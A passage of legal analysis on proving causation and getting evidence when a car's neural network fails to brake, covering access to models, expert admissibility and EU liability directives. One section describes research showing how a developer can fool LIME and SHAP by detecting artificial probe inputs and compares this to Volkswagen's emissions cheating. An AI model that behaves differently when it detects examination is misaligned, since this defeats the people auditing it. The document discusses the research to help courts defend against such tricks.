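In the braking case, the developer owns almost everything an expert would need, including the network, the training images and the computers that could train a new network. A claimant who wants to rely on an explanation must first get access to these. A judge must then admit the expert's evidence, and whoever decides the facts must understand it well enough to use it.

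### What each method requires

| Explanation | Access to the network | What else the expert needs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME or SHAP scores | Running it on chosen inputs | The accident image and, for SHAP, a baseline |
| Integrated gradients | The weights | The accident image and a baseline |
| Counterfactual with a chosen change | Running it on chosen inputs | The accident image and a realistic altered version |
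| Halpern-Pearl causes | Running it on chosen inputs | A causal model |
| Activation patching and probes | The weights and activations | Images of other scenes for comparison |
| Estimates of the effect of training | The weights | Training data and, for some methods, records saved during training |
| Retraining | The network's design and original settings | Training data, the missing night images and a lot of computing power |

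Running the network is enough to show that the car would have braked in daylight. An expert who only runs it never sees its weights or training data, so the developer has little reason to object. Retraining tests the developer's conduct, but it requires the most access and money. All the other methods work only if the developer kept the version that was in the car.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that most arguments about access concern models and data, but expertise, computing power and software tools can matter just as much. They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who cannot see the weights might learn as much from internal test results and permission to run the network many times.

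However, access to a system's code can be useless without the data. Teachers in Houston challenged a secret scoring formula that their school district used in deciding whom to dismiss. Their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but could not reproduce the scores because each one depended on data about all the other teachers. Because the teachers could not check their scores, the court allowed their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure to proceed, and the district settled. A tort claimant could not rely on the same argument, since being unable to check a network does not prove that it caused an injury.

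### Having to justify access without the evidence

Cen and colleagues reviewed 13 disputes, some of them groups of related cases, over AI and older automated systems. They started from cases they knew, a casebook and news reports, then followed citations and searched legal databases. The disputes show how defendants resist giving access, but not how often claimants fail to get it, because the sample is not random.

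Defendants typically argue that the claimant has not shown a need for the material, or that disclosing it would reveal trade secrets, violate privacy or cost too much. Together, these arguments can prevent claimants from getting the material, because they need it to show why it matters. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof".

Their most systematic evidence concerns TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and the courts declined to order disclosure in 21. The outcomes varied little with the legal test the court applied to scientific evidence.

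*State v. Pickett* (2021) was one of the three exceptions. The prosecution relied on published studies to show that TrueAllele worked, but the program's developer or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies. The developer offered an inspection at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance. Reviewers could take only handwritten notes and would face an automatic $1 million penalty for breaching confidentiality. The New Jersey appeal court found these terms too burdensome for a meaningful review and ordered disclosure under a protective order.

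Unusually, the defence could cite an audit of a similar program, FST. The audit had found that FST silently left out some of the DNA data, which no description of the method had mentioned. The auditors had FST's code only because a federal judge had ordered its disclosure in another case. All three successful requests for TrueAllele's code relied on errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software, and requests without such an example usually failed.

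In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted much less disclosure. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering, among other things, scores from a program called COMPAS that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The court held that the procedure was fair because Loomis could check the facts entered about him and dispute the scores, and because studies elsewhere had found the program reasonably accurate. It required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin. Loomis had only one set of inputs and scores, and because he could not run the program again with different inputs, he could not find out which facts had made his scores high.

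Both cases are criminal, so neither applies directly to tort. A criminal defendant has constitutional rights that an injured pedestrian lacks. But a civil claimant in a US federal court is entitled to any material that is relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the needs of the case, which is often more than a criminal defendant can demand.

The TrueAllele figures may also understate a claimant's chances of obtaining evidence about a neural network. The source code of a DNA program sets out its method step by step, so disclosing it reveals the developer's main secret. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and an expert can test the network without seeing them. A judge who would refuse to order disclosure of source code might still allow supervised tests.

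### A test for disputes over access

Cen and colleagues propose a test in three steps:

1. Compare what each side has. The request goes no further unless the claimant cannot prove the claim with their present access but could prove it with the developer's.
2. Compare the request with the minimum access needed to "reproduce the elements of the cause of action". The request passes if

$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}}\;\geq\;\frac{\text{benefit of minimum access}}{\text{risk of minimum access}}$$

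3. Let the developer propose a substitute, such as supervised testing, provided that it serves the claimant's purpose equally well and has no worse a ratio of benefit to risk.

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access independently. The risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. In the braking case, suppose the minimum is permission to run the network on the accident image. Its benefit is $200,000 and its risk is $20,000, a ratio of 10. The claimant asks for everything needed to retrain the network, which would cost $30 million to replace. If there is a 2% chance of a leak that would cost the developer $100 million, the risk is $2 million and the ratio is 15, so the request passes because its ratio is above 10. If the chance is 5%, the risk is $5 million and the ratio is 6, so the request fails.

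The result therefore depends on an estimate that the developer is best placed to make and has a reason to exaggerate. The definition of benefit is also odd because it measures how expensive the material is to replace rather than how much it would help prove the claim.

A bigger uncertainty is what counts as the minimum. In Cen and colleagues' examples, it is enough access to reproduce what the claimant observed, such as a hiring program rejecting more people from one group. That is nearly all that a claim about unequal outcomes has to prove. In the braking case, reproducing the missed pedestrian would not prove that anyone was careless or that the carelessness made a difference. A negligence claim must prove both, so a judge should treat the materials for a retraining experiment as part of the minimum if the claimant has no other way to prove causation. The third step would then let the developer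 run the experiment itself to an agreed plan, with the claimant's expert watching.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Two current civil cases show what American courts order. In one, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminates by race, age and disability. He is suing under discrimination statutes, not in tort, but like a tort claimant, he needs evidence of what the software did.

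In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied a request for data used to evaluate Workday's software for bias, because Workday said no such data existed. Cen and colleagues note that the company's fact sheet described statistical testing for bias.

In May 2026 the same court held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege. The court also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, since Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand, although some of those customers had told the claimants to ask Workday. The court did order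 Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

Workday is now using gaps in the claimants' evidence in its defence. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company argued in November that the claimants' expert had declined to give an opinion on causation and had not analysed age, because the data the claimants obtained did not include it. Workday also said that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This resembles a but-for argument, but it is weak without rates to compare, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The judge will hear the motions in March 2027.

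The developer in the braking case could try to use privilege in the same way. Its lawyers could commission a retraining experiment, learn that more night images would have saved the pedestrian, and keep the result secret. But the network and the training images would not become privileged just because the lawyers had used them. The claimant could still request them and pay to repeat the experiment.

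The claimants in *Lokken* have obtained more. They allege that UnitedHealth, a health insurer, used a program, nH Predict, to end payment for patients' nursing care, although their contracts promised that clinical staff and doctors would decide. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the program works, what its developers meant it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also identify the developers and hand over its AI review board's records on the program. It does not have to produce the program's data, rules or source code, because the judge did not consider them relevant to a claim for breach of contract.

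That distinction makes sense because the contract claim is about link 3, from output to action. If employees had to follow the program, it does not matter how the program calculated its predictions. The evidence most likely to help is therefore about people, and the order also covers performance reviews and discipline for the staff who recommended how long care should last. In a negligence claim over a wrong prediction, the same reasoning would support giving the claimant access to the model.

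In *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* (2022), Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell similarly argued that lawyers should combine explanation methods with expert evidence and the ordinary tools of civil procedure, and choose each explanation to fit a fact the claimant has to prove. They started from an Australian case against the hotel comparison site Trivago, whose advertisements implied that it would help people find the cheapest room. Expert analysis of the ranking algorithm showed that payments from booking sites influenced which offer appeared most prominently. A cheaper offer was available in 66.8% of listings. Evidence about the algorithm's general behaviour was enough because the regulator was trying to prove that the advertisements were misleading, whereas the pedestrian in the braking case needs evidence about one output.

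### Whether a judge would admit the evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may testify if it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. The US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert* lists factors for judging reliability. They are not a checklist, and many state courts use similar tests. For the braking case they might look like this:

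| Factor | SHAP report | Counterfactual test | Retraining experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others test it? | Yes, by rerunning the network | Yes, by repeating the run | Yes, by training more networks |
| Error rate | Close to guessing for some inferences | Low for the run, unknown for the altered image | Estimated from differences between networks |
| Peer review | Extensive, much of it critical | Extensive | Extensive for the technique |
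| Standards | No agreed version or baseline | None for altering a scene | None for choosing the extra images |
| Acceptance | Wide use, but disputed as proof of causation | Rerunning with one change is a basic experiment | Researchers treat it as the benchmark for cheaper estimates |

SHAP might pass most of these tests as a method for calculating Shapley values, but *Daubert* also requires the evidence to fit the question in dispute. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. Networks A and B have the same Shapley values, but only network A would have braked in daylight. A judge should therefore not let an expert conclude from a score of −0.22 for darkness that the network would have braked in daylight. The expert could still explain that they used SHAP to decide which changes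 to test.

A counterfactual test fits the question better, but the parties are likely to dispute the altered image. If the alteration changes the pedestrian's clothes or position as well as the light, the expert is likely to face the objection that got Tesla's daylight tests excluded in *Benavides*.

If an expert retrains the model, the judge is likely to ask how the expert chose the additional night images. An expert who keeps adding images until the car brakes has assumed the answer. The expert should base the number and type of images on evidence of what a careful developer would have collected, such as the developer's own guidelines. The expert should also report the uncertainty, because a jury that heard the 83% estimate from the retraining example without its wide confidence interval would think the evidence stronger than it was.

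A court can exclude an expert on procedural grounds even when the system was plainly faulty. Michigan used a program called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud, and state auditors later found that 93% of more than 22,000 fraud determinations involved no fraud. Four people sued the contractors who built it. Cen and colleagues recount that the court barred the plaintiffs' expert on algorithms because they had named him only to rebut the other side's experts, although his opinions belonged in their main case and required a full report.

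A proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. A developer that submitted an automatically generated explanation without an expert would therefore still have to meet those standards. The rule would change little in a case like *Benavides*, where experts testified for both sides. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, the standard guide for federal judges, also has a new chapter on AI.

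English civil courts have no exact equivalent of *Daubert*. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish appeal, the UK Supreme Court asked whether the evidence would assist the court, whether the witness had the necessary knowledge and was impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge supported the opinion. English judges can order the two sides to share a single expert. That could stop each side from presenting the explanation that favours it, though they might still disagree about which baseline or altered scene the expert should use.

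### When one side chooses the explanation

Researchers developed explanation methods mostly for people who want to understand their own models, but in a lawsuit, the party with the best access to the model may want the explanation to look harmless.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a developer could hide a model's bias from both explanation methods. LIME and SHAP rely on artificial inputs that often look unlike real data, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise them. Their model predicted reoffending from race alone for real people, but switched to an irrelevant feature when the detector recognised an artificial input. The explanations then tended to identify the irrelevant feature as important instead of race. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

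Volkswagen used a similar trick when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. To guard against this, an expert could take the network from a car the developer had already sold and test it on realistic scenes, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary driving than photographs with greyed-out patches are.

Few developers are likely to build such a model, and they seldom need to. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations are unsuitable when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests, because several explanations of the same output can all be technically correct. The person giving the explanation can choose the method, its settings and the comparison data. In the braking case, changing only the comparison data could halve the score for darkness.

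Checking for such choices is difficult. Gabriel Laberge and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone could select comparison data that made SHAP give a sensitive feature a low score and still passed statistical tests meant to detect tampering. In 2021 Slack and colleagues showed that counterfactual explanations can also be manipulated. They trained models that appeared to treat two groups equally but, after a tiny adjustment to the input, offered one group much easier ways to change the decision.

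Bordt and colleagues add that anyone with enough access to check an explanation could use that access to test the model directly. This gives a claimant a strong reason to ask for permission to run the network rather than for the developer's explanation of it. It also suggests that courts should require both experts to state, before either runs the network, which scenes they will test and what result would count against their side. Both the developer and the claimant would then have less room to select a convenient explanation.

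### How jurors assign blame

English judges decide nearly all negligence claims without a jury, but American juries often decide both causation and each party's share of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how 199 people in the United States would divide fault for harm involving generative AI. Each person read two of four short scenarios, including a faked kidnapping and a loss of business data, and divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the AI system, its user and the company that deployed it.

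Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both scenarios, 69 (36%) assigned the AI system some of the fault at least once. One participant assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting business data and declined to blame the company separately because the company had not been directly involved.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had started with identical answers about a leaked manuscript:

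| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Second answer, participant 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Second answer, participant 3 | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

The first participant moved all the AI system's fault to the deployer. The second divided it among the three people and companies roughly in proportion to their existing shares. The third moved it to the victim and the user, and also reduced the deployer's share. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced damages by the victim's share of the fault, the third participant's change would cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000.

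The victim's or user's share rose by more than a small margin in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system (73%). That figure depends on taking the first participant's response as correct, which is a judgement about who ought to pay. It also includes people like the second participant, who did not single anyone out for extra blame. Measured against a proportional division, the victim or user received extra blame in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This is better evidence that some people shift blame away from the deployer, but some of the changes may be second thoughts, because no comparison group answered again with the AI system still included.

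The participants also worked alone from a short description, without lawyers, a judge's directions or discussion with other jurors. But the result is still a reason for a claimant's lawyer to be careful. An expert who spends a day explaining how the network failed may encourage jurors to see the network as the wrongdoer, and some of them may then shift part of its blame to the pedestrian. The lawyer could reduce that risk by having the expert connect each finding to a decision that someone at the developer made.

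Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the explanations that people received, so their study cannot show whether this would work. A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues comes somewhat closer. Mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan if an AI program had detected it. In a case about a missed brain bleed, they were more lenient when they also learned how often the program raised false alarms. That information helped them judge how much a careful doctor should have relied on the program, although it explained nothing about the scan itself.

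## How has the European Union dealt with outputs that nobody can explain?

Legislators can help a claimant who cannot explain a network's output by telling courts to presume part of what the explanation would have proved. In September 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published drafts of two directives that took this approach. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law. The draft on defective products became law in 2024 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, but the draft on fault-based claims never became law.

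### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) covered claims under national law that depend on fault, such as negligence. It did not change any country's definition of fault or standard of proof. The Commission was concerned that opacity could make it excessively difficult to prove that something the defendant was responsible for had led to a particular output.

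Article 3 would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category for which the EU's AI Act sets stricter rules. An injured person could have asked for an order even before suing, if the company had refused an earlier request and the known facts made a claim plausible. The court would have limited the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and protected trade secrets. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the duty of care to which the evidence related.

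Article 4 would have required courts to presume that the defendant's fault caused the output if three conditions held:

- The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output led to the damage.

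The presumption would have covered the steps from conduct to model (link 1) and from model to output. The claimant would still have had to prove the steps from output to action (link 3) and from action to harm (link 4).

The Commission gave examples of what "reasonably likely" meant. If someone used an AI system outside its intended area of operation and the damage happened there, the fault probably influenced the output, but a failure to register the system with an authority probably didn't influence it.

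Several exceptions narrowed the presumption:

- Against the provider of a high-risk system that had to meet the AI Act's detailed requirements, only a breach of certain requirements counted as fault. They included the quality of training data, human oversight and accuracy.
- For any high-risk system, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove causation.
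- For other systems, it applied only if the court found that proving causation was excessively difficult.
- Against a private user, it applied only if that person had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set the operating conditions when required and able to do so.

The proposal also excluded cases in which an AI system merely advised a person who then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that the damage could be traced to a human act, so proof would be no harder than usual. This reasoning is convincing if the person acted carelessly, but much less so for the patients in Selbst's argument, whose doctors reasonably followed a wrong result that looked right. Those patients have no claim against their doctors, and tracing the result back to the developer is as hard for them as for the pedestrian in the braking case.

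### The braking case under the proposal

The AI Act classes a network that is a safety component of a car as high-risk, but leaves the detailed requirements to vehicle law. The pedestrian would therefore have had to prove a breach of some other duty, such as the ordinary duty of care in national law. The developer could also have resisted disclosure because, according to the Commission's notes on Article 3, requests could not go to parties with no obligations under the AI Act.

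Suppose the court nevertheless found that the developer had carelessly used too few night images. The network missed a pedestrian in the dark, so the shortage is reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The pedestrian could use the car's fixed braking rule and its stopping distance to prove that the low score led to the collision. The court would then have presumed that the shortage caused the low score, and the pedestrian would not have had to pay for 40 retrained networks.

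The claimant might still have needed an explanation to rely on the presumption. If the accident had happened in daylight beside a striped van, nothing at the scene would have suggested that a shortage of night images caused it. The claimant would have needed an expert to discover the effect of the stripes and to show that night photographs would have included more stripes. The developer could then have replied that the duty to collect night images was not "directly intended" to prevent accidents in daylight.

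The developer could have tried to rebut the presumption with the same retraining experiment. In the version where 12 of 20 carefully trained networks still failed, the chance that the omission mattered was only 33%. That might not have been enough, because the Commission's example of a successful rebuttal was proof that the fault "could not have caused the damage", and a 33% chance means it could have. But this was only an example, and a national court might have accepted proof that the fault probably made no difference.

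The presumption would not have solved the problem of two sufficient causes. In network B, both firms that supplied training images were careless, and either firm's carelessness alone was enough to stop the car from braking. Each firm could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the car would have failed to brake even if that firm had taken care. The claimant would then have had to rely on national rules about multiple causes, which the Commission deliberately left unchanged.

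### Why the Commission withdrew it

The proposal was a compromise from the start. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission's public consultation drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported both making proof easier and imposing strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate and warned against shifting the burden of proof completely. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the least intrusive option and promised to reconsider strict liability five years after the new rules took effect.

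It also argued that businesses would benefit, because 27 different national approaches would make their liability hard to predict and insure. It estimated the gain at between €500 million and €1.1 billion in additional market value in 2025. Nobody can now test this forecast, which came from an economic model.

According to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, legislators suspended work on it until they had adopted the AI Act. A September 2024 study for the Parliament then recommended that the rules include general-purpose AI and suggested replacing the directive with a regulation on liability for all software, which would apply directly in every member state.

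On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. It left open the possibility of another approach. Axel Voss, the German member who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that the decision would leave the law uncertain and mainly benefit large technology companies. But the Parliament was divided, and in May its committee on the internal market and consumer protection called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

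"Unnecessary" is fair in the braking case, because a pedestrian hit by a car can use the new rules on defective products. It is less fair for an applicant who loses money because a lender's network wrongly rejects them. The product rules do not cover that loss, so the applicant has to prove fault and causation under national law without the presumption.

### Software as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Article 4 defines software as a product, which remains an open question in the United States. The only software the directive excludes is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A patient can therefore make a product claim over a stand-alone program that reads medical scans, as well as over a network inside a machine.

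A product is defective under Article 7 if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider all the circumstances, and several of those on the directive's list suit neural networks:

- the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale;
- foreseeable use, which for a car includes driving at night;
- for a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to fulfil that purpose.

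The last of these would help the pedestrian if the court treated the car's automatic braking system as a product with that purpose. However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so an expert who trained a better network would also have to show that the public could expect that level of safety.

Article 9 lets a claimant who has presented a plausible case obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. Unlike the withdrawn proposal, it applies only once a lawsuit has begun and is not limited to high-risk AI. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant. A court may order either side to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate.

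This last power comes close to a right to an explanation. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update, a defendant may have to compile and organise its evidence instead of just handing over documents. Nobody can understand a file of millions of weights, so a court could reasonably ask for test results and a description of the network. But the duty concerns evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Ordering the developer to run a new counterfactual test would stretch those words, and ordering 20 newly trained networks would stretch them much further.

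### When a court presumes a defect or causation

Article 10 begins with the usual rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then requires courts to make several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

A court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule intended to protect against the risk in question, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with it.

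The most important presumption for opaque networks is in Article 10(4). A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if, even after disclosure:

1. the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity; and
2. the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

Claimants who say an AI system is too hard to explain should give arguments for this excessive difficulty, but they need not prove it or explain the system's specific characteristics. DataGuidance, a legal information service, points to recital 48 in the directive's introduction as the source.

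The value of this presumption depends on the ordinary standard of proof. Irish courts use the balance of probabilities, so if "likely" means more likely than not, a claimant there who can meet the second condition has nearly won already. German courts normally require the judge to be convinced, which takes considerably more than a 51% probability. In the example where a better network would have detected 48 of the 60 missed pedestrians, the 80% chance that the defect mattered would satisfy an Irish court without the presumption. It might not convince a German judge, but it would probably be enough to show that causation was likely.

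The two directives therefore helped claimants at different points:

| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claimant have to prove carelessness? | Yes, unless the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order | No |
| What can the court presume about causation? | That the defendant's fault led to the output | That the defect led to the damage |
| Who proves that the output led to the damage? | The claimant | The claimant, unless the court presumes causation |
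| Who can claim? | Anyone with a claim based on fault under national law | Individuals, not companies |
| For what losses? | Any that national law covers | Death, injury, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and loss of data not used for work |

### The braking case under the Product Liability Directive

Suppose the carmaker placed the car on the market in January 2027. (The 1985 rules still apply to cars placed on the market before 9 December 2026, even if the accident happens years later.) The pedestrian could try several ways to get a court to find that the car was defective.

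The failure to brake is probably not an "obvious malfunction", because even a good network misses some pedestrians in the dark. Breach of a safety rule would be more promising if a rule covered performance at night. If cars had to detect pedestrians in 90% of a set of night scenes, and this model detected them in only 85%, an expert could prove the breach by running the test, without anyone having to know why the network failed.

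Without such a rule, the pedestrian could argue that proof is excessively difficult. The carmaker would reply that the pedestrian now has the network and the accident image, and that an expert can run any number of tests on them. Those tests could show whether the car would have braked in daylight, but not how a network with the expected level of safety would have behaved, since somebody would have to build that network. Better explanation methods could therefore make the presumption harder to obtain, but only if they help establish the particular fact the claimant must prove.

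Once the court accepts that the network was defective because it performed poorly at night, it must presume that the defect caused the collision, since hitting a pedestrian in the dark is typical of that defect. This matters most if the accident image no longer exists. The claimant would ordinarily bear the risk that nobody could replay the scene, but the presumption shifts that risk to the carmaker.

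The directive also avoids some of the difficulty with network B. The claimant can sue the carmaker, which is liable for defective components it put into the car. The court then compares the safety of the whole car with the safety a person is entitled to expect. If a car with that level of safety would have braked, it doesn't matter that care by one image supplier alone would not have been enough. Article 13 also prevents the court from reducing the carmaker's liability to the victim because somebody else, such as the person who parked the van, contributed to the accident. The jury in *Benavides* found the driver 67% responsible. Under Article 13, Tesla would have owed the victims their full compensation and would have had to recover the driver's share from him.

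A carmaker could still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is whether the defect could be discovered, so the striped van's developer would need to show more than that nobody knew stripes could hide a pedestrian's outline. Existing methods were enough to test for this by photographing pedestrians beside striped vans. The relevant period also includes the time when the product was within the manufacturer's control, which the directive defines to include the ability to supply software updates. An explanation that an expert published in March could therefore weaken the defence to a claim over an accident in June, even if the car was sold in January.

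### National laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

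A state's delay in putting a directive into national law matters because a claimant cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as that law's wording allows. If that is not enough, the claimant may have to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

The national laws may also differ on when explaining a network is too hard. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids states to be more or less strict than its text. Finland will continue, as the directive permits, to exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps that defence for most products. The European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, has asked the Commission for guidance on the Article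 10 presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Claimants and companies cannot know how much difficulty is excessive until courts decide some cases.

### Whether presumptions are a substitute for explanations

The legal scholar Ljupcho Grozdanovski criticised both directives in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (2024), arguing that presumptions excuse the parties from giving the explanations that a fair trial needs. If a court presumes that a defect caused a collision, it can order the carmaker to pay without anyone establishing why the car did not brake. The parties may never learn what happened or what the carmaker should have done differently.

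Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded, by contrast, that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof because a system's behaviour is difficult to explain. They considered what a victim would have to prove in three use cases, involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. These cases are hypothetical, so they cannot show how often real claims would fail. The claimants in *Benavides* won without a lighter burden, but few people harmed by a cleaning robot could afford a case like that.

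The disagreement is partly about what happens after a court applies a presumption. The defendant can rebut the presumption, so a carmaker with a good explanation has a strong reason to produce it. Without the presumption, the carmaker could stay silent and wait for the claimant's proof to fail. In a case between a pedestrian and the network's developer, a presumption therefore seems more likely to make the developer give an explanation than withhold one.

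Grozdanovski's concern is stronger when the defendant cannot explain the output either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the Product Liability Directive also makes the importer liable. An importer may never have had access to the weights or training data, so it could face a presumption it cannot rebut. It can try to recover any damages it pays from the manufacturer later, but that does not help it defend against the original claim.

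### What national courts may have to do anyway

The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive may matter less than it seems. Rimkute, in *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal*, argues that EU law will still push national courts towards similar results. The argument rests on the principle of effectiveness, under which national rules must not make it excessively difficult to enforce rights that come from EU law:

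1. In *Crehan* and *Manfredi*, which concerned competition law, the Court of Justice held that people could claim compensation for breaches of EU law even though the EU had no common rules on liability for them.
2. The AI Act sets duties for the developers and deployers of AI systems, so a claim over a breach of those duties also enforces EU law.
3. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the court held that banning circumstantial evidence, or insisting on medical research to prove causation, would undermine the old product liability rules.
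4. A national court that demanded direct proof of how a breach of the AI Act led to an output would create a similar obstacle, so it may have to rely on presumptions.

Courts already have ways to deal with outputs that nobody can explain. Rimkute mentions *res ipsa loquitur*, the French practice of inferring a cause by excluding the alternatives, and the inference that evidence a party withholds would have harmed its case. On this view, the Commission's proposal mostly wrote down what courts already did, and the controversy over it was overstated.

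The argument is plausible, but two steps are weaker than the others. *Crehan* and *Manfredi* involved prohibitions that individuals could rely on directly in court, whereas the technical duties in the AI Act may not all give an injured person a right to compensation. In *Sanofi Pasteur*, a man had developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither confirmed nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice allowed judges to infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, but rejected a rule under which certain facts would always establish causation. That ruling supports weighing the evidence in each case more than it supports a general presumption.

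It would also give the pedestrian little help in a negligence claim, because the AI Act's detailed duties do not apply directly to the car. A judge who may infer causation might decide not to, whereas Article 4 of the withdrawn proposal would have required the presumption once its conditions were met.

### Explanations as a defence

Presumptions make explanations more useful to defendants. A carmaker facing a presumption of causation could run the accident image through a network with the expected level of safety and show that the car would still not have braked. It could also show that the output had an innocent cause. If a stone had cracked the camera lens a minute before the accident, and repairing the damaged part of the image raised the score from 0.42 to 0.70, the crack would explain the failure better than the training data would.

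An explanation that satisfies one EU law may not satisfy another. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz et al., 2024) compares what several areas of European and German law require, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. It concludes that each area requires explanations with different properties and that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements. The methods fall short mainly on correctness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the model did, and on estimating how confident one can be in the explanation.

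In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required an explanation clear enough for a customer to understand and contest a decision. A carmaker's rebuttal must instead convince a court that a particular defect did not cause a particular injury. A SHAP report may be clear, but it cannot distinguish network A from network B and includes no estimate of how likely it is to mislead, so a court should not treat it as a rebuttal.

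The carmaker also chooses what to submit. It could run ten versions of a careful network on the accident image and present only the one that failed. The claimant can use Article 9 to request the other results and the means to repeat the test. If the carmaker does not disclose relevant evidence that the court has required, the court must presume that the car was defective.
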